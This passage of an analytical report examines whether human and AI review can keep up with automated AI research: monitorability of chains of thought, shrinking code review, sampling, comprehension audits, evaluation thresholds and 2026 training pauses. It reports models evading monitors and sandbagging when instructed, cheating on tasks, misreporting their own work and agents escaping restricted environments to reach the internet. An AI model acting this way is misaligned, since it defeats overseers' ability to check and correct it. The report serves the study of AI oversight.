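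The investigators also had reason to be cautious because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR didn't notice any lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected one.

Some parts of the audit were easier to verify because someone could look up the answers, which is usually not possible when judging whether a summary of an agent's motives is fair. To find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts, the investigators took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board. They also compared their estimates of when the agents had acted with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

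METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available. The Decoder reported METR as saying that a broader inquiry, including into how training had produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months. AI gave the investigators a useful account of what had happened, but they were less confident in it than they would have been with a simpler incident that they could examine by hand.

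### Can reviewers still read a model's reasoning?

The investigators could also read the agents' chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the investigation would have been much harder without them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). Chains of thought have been one of the main sources of monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can tell what a model is doing, including whether it is about to cause harm.

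*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described reading a model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect form of oversight that developers could easily lose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

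A model's ability to control its own chain of thought is a warning sign, because a model that can leave a word out of its reasoning on request might also be able to leave out a plan. Researchers test this ability by asking a model to answer a question while following a rule about its reasoning, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics question. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such rules only 0.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

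By September the results were different. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives OpenAI's results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 per cent. The March figure isn't directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at its highest reasoning settings had no chain of thought, so a monitor would have had only the model's actions to check.

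OpenAI acknowledged a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in the documentation for its Astra model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

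These findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. That is encouraging, but the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and monitors caught half as much of it. OpenAI's other alignment tests make that less likely to be the whole explanation, though they don't show how much of the fall in flags is due to better behaviour.

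OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. This should make elaborate sabotage of a research project harder to conceal. But an agent that notices a flaw in its own experiment needs hardly any reasoning to leave it out of the write-up.

The decline may continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Better initial training and some changes in architecture improved models' unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase their control over what they write. The study that accompanied the March results had found that one kind of reinforcement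 learning greatly reduced this control, so the effect may depend on how developers use reinforcement learning. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but expect chains of thought to become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent.

Competition could speed up the loss of readable reasoning in AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by an architecture OpenAI had reportedly used in Astra, mainly because they feared other companies would copy it and take it further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. According to OpenAI's documentation for a later model, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that model evades monitoring better than Astra in some tests and is more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

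### When a weaker checker is good enough

A checker doesn't have to be as capable as the author if it is trustworthy and has more time. Someone who falsifies accounts may be much cleverer than the auditor, but the auditor can go through every receipt. Similarly, a company could have an older model it trusts spend ten hours checking each hour of a newer model's work.

Extra time helps when the reviewer could find a flaw but might overlook it. If a weak reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw on each independent attempt, it will miss the flaw in all ten attempts less than 3 per cent of the time. But if 20 per cent of flaws involve something the reviewer doesn't understand, more attempts won't find them. Even if its chance of spotting a flaw on each attempt still averaged 30 per cent across all flaws, it would miss about 21 per cent of them after ten attempts.

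The work also has to divide into parts that the weaker checker can judge. The checker can compare each number in a paper with the logs, rerun the experiments and confirm that the code does what the author claims. It may not be able to tell whether a new theory of how models generalise is right, however long it spends, because the difficulty isn't confined to any one part. The checker also needs the original logs and code, not just the author's summary.

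An older model is easier to trust because people have had longer to test it and it is less capable of complicated deception. But an honest model can still have poor judgement. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol was honest in METR's audit, it lost data and described deceptive behaviour too charitably. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing its instructions, but only because they had read enough of the original material to see what was going wrong.

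A trusted checker can also lose its value if a company trains new agents to satisfy it, because training tends to leave the flaws that the checker misses. The company can guard against this by keeping at least one other checker out of training. If the checker used in training keeps rating the agents' work higher but the other one does not, the agents are probably learning to pass the check instead of doing better research.

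## Will human review slow AI research down, or be dropped?

A company that doesn't trust AI reviewers can insist that a person approve every result. AI research then can't outrun human checking, because the agents have to wait. If the research lead's team can approve five new methods a month, the company adopts at most five a month, however many the agents invent. This works only while the company is willing to wait, and the faster the agents get, the more progress it gives up by waiting.

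### The price of waiting for people

Imagine a research project that takes people 100 days, including ten days of review. Agents then learn to do everything except the review 50 times as fast. The other 90 days shrink to 1.8, the review still takes ten, and the project takes 11.8 days, so it goes about 8.5 times as fast as before. More generally, if people keep a share *s* of the work and the rest goes *k* times faster, the speed-up is

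1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However fast the agents become, the speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*, which is 10 in this example. The company therefore has much more to gain from reducing human review than from making the agents even faster. If it hands eight of the ten review days to AI systems that also work 50 times as fast, people keep only 2 per cent of the work and the speed-up rises to about 25.

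| How much faster agents work (*k*) | Speed-up if people keep 10% | Speed-up if people keep 2% | Advantage of the lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 times |
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 1.6 times |
| 50 | 8.5 | 25 | 3.0 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 48 | 4.8 times |

Careful review slows a company down very little while its agents are slow. A company that keeps its reviewers today may still drop them once doing so would triple its speed.

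The formula exaggerates the pressure in two ways. Agents can start other projects while one waits for approval, so a delay mainly holds up work that builds on the unapproved result. Shortages of computing power also reduce the speedup from cutting review. If 30 of the original 100 days were spent waiting for chips, and agents couldn't shorten that wait, cutting human review from ten days to two would speed up the project by only about a quarter. But the formula also assumes that review takes no longer than it used to, which is optimistic if the research is getting harder to follow.

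### What AI companies say about their own reviewing

Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and only review it. The company predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if staff can't review code as fast as Claude produces it.

Anthropic already has Claude automatically review proposed changes before they enter its codebase. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the tool can catch some that human review misses. To find out whether it could replace human review, the company would also have to count the bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed.

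AI companies are already moving away from human code review, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Its evidence about the companies is mostly statements by staff. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in July that the company was on the third of his "steps of AI adoption" and pushing towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews protect the codebase and people deal only with exceptions. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who goes by the pseudonym roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

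These accounts from both companies describe the same change, though people who post about their work online may rely on AI more than their colleagues do. A researcher can also understand an experiment without reading every line of its code. Neither company publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce.

Bodkin and colleagues could measure review only in public code, so they studied open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters to June 2026. People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use. But by the end of the period, reviewers wrote 54 per cent fewer comments per line on those changes than in early 2024, and 64 per cent fewer on changes made with AI.

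By then, regular contributors were submitting almost three times as much code. Spreading the same number of comments over that much code would produce a fall of about this size, so reviewers may be working as hard as before but examining a smaller share of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

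### A software company that doubled its output

The best record of what happens inside a company comes from a business software firm, not an AI developer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the firm and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

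The company reached its target after ten months, when the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI itself accounted for about a 1.5-fold increase. The company also had more active developers, so total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

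Human review also became more superficial. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while people still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

People did more substantive reviewing in total, although these percentages don't show it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. Reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the original 100 and 65 of the later 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

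Human review did slow the company down a little. Pull requests labelled by the company as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than otherwise similar ones. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes automatically. The company kept up, He and colleagues conclude, by routing work around human reviewers rather than by getting them to review faster.

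Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that merged was roughly flat, slipping from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, and it suggests that much of the lost human review had not been preventing obvious failures.

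The merge rate, however, is almost useless as a measure of how good the reviewing is, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it will produce a very high one. The revert rate is more informative, but a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change. If 20 of 1,000 changes are flawed and people notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 1 per cent. If 80 of 2,000 are flawed and people notice and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 1 per cent, although flaws are twice as common and 60 remain in the product instead of 10.

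He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures would be even weaker at an AI company. Customers complain when a feature breaks, but people may not notice when a new training method makes a model slightly more likely to conceal its mistakes.

### Reviewing a sample

A company can cut human review without abandoning it by having people check a random sample. If a share *p* of all outputs has a certain flaw, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one example is

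1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Reviewers who check a sample of 100 outputs have a 63 per cent chance of finding a flaw present in 1 per cent of all outputs, but only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one present in 0.1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to check about 300 outputs in the first case and 3,000 in the second.

A sample of 300 outputs is about as informative when agents produce a million as when they produce 10,000, so a company can monitor a common flaw without hiring more reviewers as output grows. But sampling doesn't fix the outputs that nobody checks. If agents produce 30,000 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is flawed, a daily sample of 100 will contain a flawed one about every ten days. By then, about 300 flawed outputs will have gone through unchecked. If reviewers recognise only half the flaws they see, they will take about 20 days to catch one.

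Reviewers are more likely to catch a flaw if they check the outputs where flaws are most likely. If half of these flaws occur in the riskiest 5 per cent of outputs, then 1 per cent of that group is flawed, and a sample of 100 from it will catch at least one flaw 63 per cent of the time. Some checks should still be random, because an agent that learns which outputs get checked could put its flaws in others.

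The research lead also has to decide when to check. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" for the checks still to be done on a result that people have started to rely on. An untested idea does no harm as long as everyone treats it as a guess. The debt begins when someone uses the idea to design an experiment or support another claim. The paper's example is the collection of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, some of which were later revised or withdrawn.

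One proposal is to use decision gates, where an accountable person must either get the outstanding checks done or explicitly accept the risk. Suppose the choice of a training method depends on ten results, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so that the chance of at least one error is about 40 per cent. At a gate, the research lead would have people check those ten and leave hundreds of less important results unchecked. She would need an accurate map of which results depend on which. AI agents could draft the map, but a person would have to make sure that it left nothing out.

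### Can staff explain what they approved?

Reviewers could approve work at every gate without understanding it. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it, rather than testing the research itself.

Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice. It lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

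At least one person has to be able to explain each important part of the design, how the code behaves and why the team made the choices it did. The team must also be familiar with the results and any anomalies. It doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field could.

The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must stop releasing or internally using any system that depends on the contribution until the team has made up for what it didn't understand. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to bluff.

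A fairly small number of audits could expose a widespread loss of understanding. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. Preparing to pass the audits would take more time than the audits themselves. Staff would have to understand work that they might otherwise have approved at a glance, and the time they spend on this counts towards the human share *s*. If people need 10 per cent of a project's time to understand it, strict audits would stop the company from cutting *s* to 2 per cent. At *k* = 50, the company would lose two thirds of its potential speed.

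No AI company has tried comprehension audits yet. They would require giving outsiders deep access to a company's work, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised such access to some independent evaluators. A team could also pass an audit with a flawed method, because the proposed grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, and people who can explain a method's design may still miss a harmful effect on the model. The audits would therefore help more against careless approval than against a well-hidden flaw.

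### Where future reviewers would come from

People learn to review research partly by doing research. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the expertise needed for checking as a stock that grows with study and practice and fades without them:

change in expertise = δ × study^γ × (practice + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − *d* × expertise

Here δ is how readily people learn, γ is how much study matters relative to practice, σ is how closely simulated practice resembles real practice, and *d* is the rate at which expertise fades. Study and practice are multiplied together, so no amount of study can make up for having no practice.

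If γ is 0.5 and there is no simulated practice, people would build expertise half as fast once agents took over three quarters of the hands-on work. If agents took over all of it and expertise faded by 10 per cent a year, half of the existing expertise would be gone in about seven years. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, because automating junior work removes the training that future experts need.

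They haven't measured these quantities for AI researchers, so the seven years are only an illustration. There is some experimental evidence that AI help can interfere with learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster on average. The experiments tested people who were new to one library, and people who already have the skills may lose them more slowly.

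If junior researchers no longer get practice at finding faults, the damage would depend on when superhuman AI research arrives. Most of today's experts would still be working in 2028, but by 2040 a company might have few people who had ever found a subtle fault on their own. A company could prevent this with high-quality simulated practice, such as having junior researchers look for known errors in old experiments without AI.

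Catalini and colleagues describe a second problem, the Codifier's Curse. When an expert corrects an AI system, the correction becomes training data that helps the system handle similar cases without her. A company building AI reviewers would welcome this. But once the AI reviewer catches the faults she used to catch, the expert could seem unnecessary, even if nobody has tested it on faults new to them both.

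### Competition

Skipping a check can save a company money even when it's bad for everyone else. Catalini and colleagues argue that companies will weigh the cost of checking against the damage they would bear themselves, not the total damage. Suppose a check costs $10,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of preventing $5 million of damage, a tenth of which would fall on the company. The company saves $10,000 by skipping the check, and its own expected loss is only $5,000. The total expected loss, including the company's share, is $50,000.

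Competition gives companies a reason to cut human review. If agents worked 50 times as fast as people, a company that left 2 per cent of the work to people could do in four months what a company that left them 10 per cent would do in a year. The slower company might have to choose between reviewing less and falling behind.

Anthropic argued in June that the world should be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, Scientific American reported. Any company can stop its own work, but Anthropic wants a way to stop without letting someone less careful take the lead.

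### The pauses of 2026

Despite this pressure, AI developers paused some of their work in 2026. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research. Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

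OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

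In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Of these decisions, this is the strongest evidence that a company will act on what its checks find, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over how the model behaved. One of the model's faults, misreporting its own work, is what reviewers of AI research have to worry about.

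The delay was short, though. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later and days before Anthropic's stock market debut. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is the first public model OpenAI has rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI says the model still tends to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

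OpenAI also restarted training before outsiders had confirmed that its defences worked. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research described several new vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

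The pauses show that companies will accept some loss of speed. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 per cent of a year, and much of its other work continued. If agents were 50 times as fast as people, keeping a tenth of the work for people would reduce a company's potential speed by two thirds for as long as the policy lasted. No developer has yet had to decide whether to accept a loss that large.

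OpenAI has also made lasting changes, but mostly to automated checking. Help Net Security reports that the expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Software inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to AI investigators. People see likely violations of critical security limits, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is therefore willing to spend a lot of computing power on checking, as long as it keeps up with the company's agents.

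On the present evidence, companies will probably keep people in charge of a few important decisions, but those people will review a shrinking share of the work behind each decision. Companies may still stop when something goes visibly wrong. OpenAI has promised to respond, by slowing or stopping if appropriate, "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk". But the promise depends on finding the risk, and as people read less of the research, a company has to rely more on its monitors and tests to find it.

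## Would evaluations give warning in time?

AI companies test their models partly to learn about a danger before it arrives. The research lead would want a warning while her team could still check the agents' work and had time to prepare for when it couldn't. For that, the company needs a measure that still distinguishes better models from worse ones, a threshold set in advance, and enough time to act once a model reaches it. If the company chooses the threshold after seeing the score, it can usually find a reason to choose a slightly higher one.

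### How early the alarm has to go off

Suppose the ability of a company's agents doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace for time horizons, and an evaluation and its review take two months. By the time the result arrives, the newest agents are about 1.4 times (2^(2/4)) as able as the ones tested.

The company also needs time to respond. If it takes another six months to tighten security and train reviewers, eight months pass in all, and ability quadruples. The alarm therefore has to go off well below the level that worries the company:

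alarm level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(total delay ÷ doubling time)

If the company thinks agents with a time horizon of 160 hours would be too much for its current checks, it should set the alarm at 40 hours. But if the time horizon started doubling every two months, agents would go from 40 hours to 160 in four months, half the time the company needs. A lower threshold would allow for this, but it would cause more false alarms, and staff might stop taking the alarm seriously.

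Real reviews can take longer than two months. METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. If ability doubled every four months, it would have grown about 1.9-fold in that time.

### Tests that run out

If a model succeeds at most of METR's longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than the tasks can measure well, and the estimate depends on a few results. *METR Time Horizons* describes a January 2026 revision that added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the new set, and it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. A company that had set its warning threshold at 40 hours couldn't have used these tasks to tell when a model reached it.

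Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. In June METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. Counting those attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have managed some of the tasks honestly, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. If time horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about a year and a half. The choice of scoring rule could therefore shift the estimate by more time than a company had allowed for its response.

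Longer tasks would help, but they are slow to make. Someone has to work full-time for about a month to find out that a task takes 160 hours. If three people each attempted 20 such tasks, they would need 9,600 hours in total, or about five years of one person's work. METR could estimate the times instead, but the results would be somewhat less accurate.

Companies have the same trouble with their own tests. *wunan's shortform*, an online forum post, quotes a thread about one of Anthropic's system cards, the documentation that accompanies a new model. According to the thread, Anthropic described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation and had little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration. A model that fails simple research tasks is unlikely to transform research, so these tests are useful as long as models fail them. Once models pass, the company has to rely on softer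 evidence, such as asking its staff how much the model helps them.

Some tests also contain errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that models often failed. Of these, at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

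OpenAI's audit covered 27.6 per cent of the benchmark's problems, so the faulty ones made up at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might have scored only 84 per cent, the same as a model that could solve no more than that. Errors like these hide progress near the top of the scale, where a company most needs to see it. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, so it is hard to know whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

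These mistakes are also discouraging evidence about human checking, because the problems were supposed to have known answers and many people had an interest in getting them right.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for the speed of the company's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but quotes Anthropic's documents directly, describes two ways of reaching it. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its models could improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace.

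For the policy to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubled pace, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. METR objected to the survey's design and also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

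METR was reassured partly by its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research since its release. The second reason is sensible, but it can't give early warning because it depends on waiting to see whether anything happens. METR asked Anthropic for evidence that would show changes sooner.

The review also lagged behind the technology. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report made no claims about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that METR had already evaluated in March.

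Anthropic said in its August report that the speed-up was still below 2. Its private estimate was only just below 2. Brinsa reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2".

A threshold isn't much use without a rule for uncertain results. If errors in either direction were equally likely, an estimate of 1.97 would mean the chance that the true value was above the threshold of 2 was slightly less than half. Anthropic believed its estimate erred on the high side, which would lower that chance, though perhaps not by much. A company that responds only when its central estimate passes 2 may treat a 45 per cent chance of having crossed the threshold as if it were zero. It could instead decide beforehand to respond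 when the chance reaches, say, 20 per cent.

September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a speed-up of at least 1.5, which is consistent with the private August estimate of 2.

METR found it plausible in November that the July models had crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the researchers working on the question at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. But Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that, on her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, the company now appeared to have crossed the threshold.

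Her reading fits most of the conditions. METR had estimated that progress was faster by a factor of about 2, attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no clear obstacle to more. Her reading is weakest on the baseline. The policy requires Anthropic to compare its present pace both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without that help. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. A factor of 2 by METR's method could therefore be less than 2 by Anthropic's.

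Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings for investors changed almost weekly. Zinner compares three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might be about to meet the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

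The last filing came a day after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic said in the model's system card that it didn't think Mythos 5.2 met the threshold, though it wasn't certain. This is consistent with the filing, which is about the company's progress as a whole and the models it expects to build.

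The filing is so far only a partial reply to METR. On 5 November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an analysis that would also cover where the company stands against its policy and what new safety measures it will take. The determination came five days later, without most of that detail. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when it expected it. It said it was still considering the implications and would report further.

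### Was this a warning in time?

Anthropic was right to base its determination on what it expected, because benchmark scores lag behind the research. By the time scores rise faster, the company has already done the work that caused the rise. But Anthropic's scores had been rising faster since October 2025, thirteen months before that determination. It had reasons to wait, since AI probably wasn't the main cause at first and a short burst can look like a trend.

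The threshold was also supposed to give Anthropic time to prepare. According to Rodriguez, the company planned to have measures in place by the time it reached the threshold to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. Under the plan Zinner describes, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", the company would record all critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and to improve the tests of its own safeguards. By the company's own standard, the warning came in time for these measures only if they are ready now.

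More drastic action depends on other companies. According to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, Anthropic's founders accepted in a letter to investors that safe development might require slower progress, particularly when AI systems are speeding it up. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that Anthropic won't slow down alone. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

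### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the removed information. The findings depended largely on that information.

METR's data included measurements of algorithmic efficiency and forecasts for a future model. Readers of the public version can redraw the graph of benchmark scores but can't test the unreleased models that produced the newest points. They also can't follow most of the reasoning behind METR's guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, or see the forecasts that would help them judge whether Anthropic was right to say it had met its threshold.

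One dispute shows how this limits criticism. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord, like dprkay, allowed for a one-off jump at Mythos, which came from a much larger training run. With that allowance, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic had left in. Shlegeris may be right, but Ord can't respond to METR's other reasons because he hasn't seen them.

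Outsiders can do some checking. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to examine METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced. A test like his can support the claim that Anthropic sped up, but it can't show much about the causes inside the company.

In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the details were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said the company was still weighing the decision. When METR published its assessment, it said the redactions made the public rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so publishing it wouldn't have settled everything,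 though it would have let more people try to interpret it.

Anthropic doesn't always remove evidence when it has the right to. It could have vetoed METR's October review of another part of the August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). According to the review, Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review relied only on the internal risk report, so it probably contained less that a competitor could use.

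Both sides have a reasonable case if the only choices are to publish the evidence or hide it, but a company could also show it in confidence to people with the power to act. In their paper on measuring the automation of AI research, Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measurements only with auditors or important government decision-makers. Mowshowitz would have the US Congress subpoena the full report. Either approach would protect the details from competitors better than publication and let someone outside the company and METR judge whether the warning was justified.

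### Other ways to get a warning

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies, governments and researchers to track. These seven are the most relevant to whether people would get a warning about AI research or its oversight.

| Metric | What it would record | When it would change | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | What AI systems could do | Before companies automate the work | Fairly low |
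| Controlled trials comparing people and AI | How well each does the same research | Before companies automate the work | Much higher |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far companies rely on AI for important choices | As reliance grows | Fairly low |
| Researchers' use of time | How much time people spend on review and other work | As their jobs change | Fairly low |
| AI permission lists | What companies allow AI systems to do | When companies grant new powers | Fairly low |
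| AI subversion incidents | Cases in which AI systems undermine oversight | After an incident | Somewhat higher |
| Retrospectives on oversight | Flaws in AI-generated research that reviewers missed | After someone finds the flaws | Highest |

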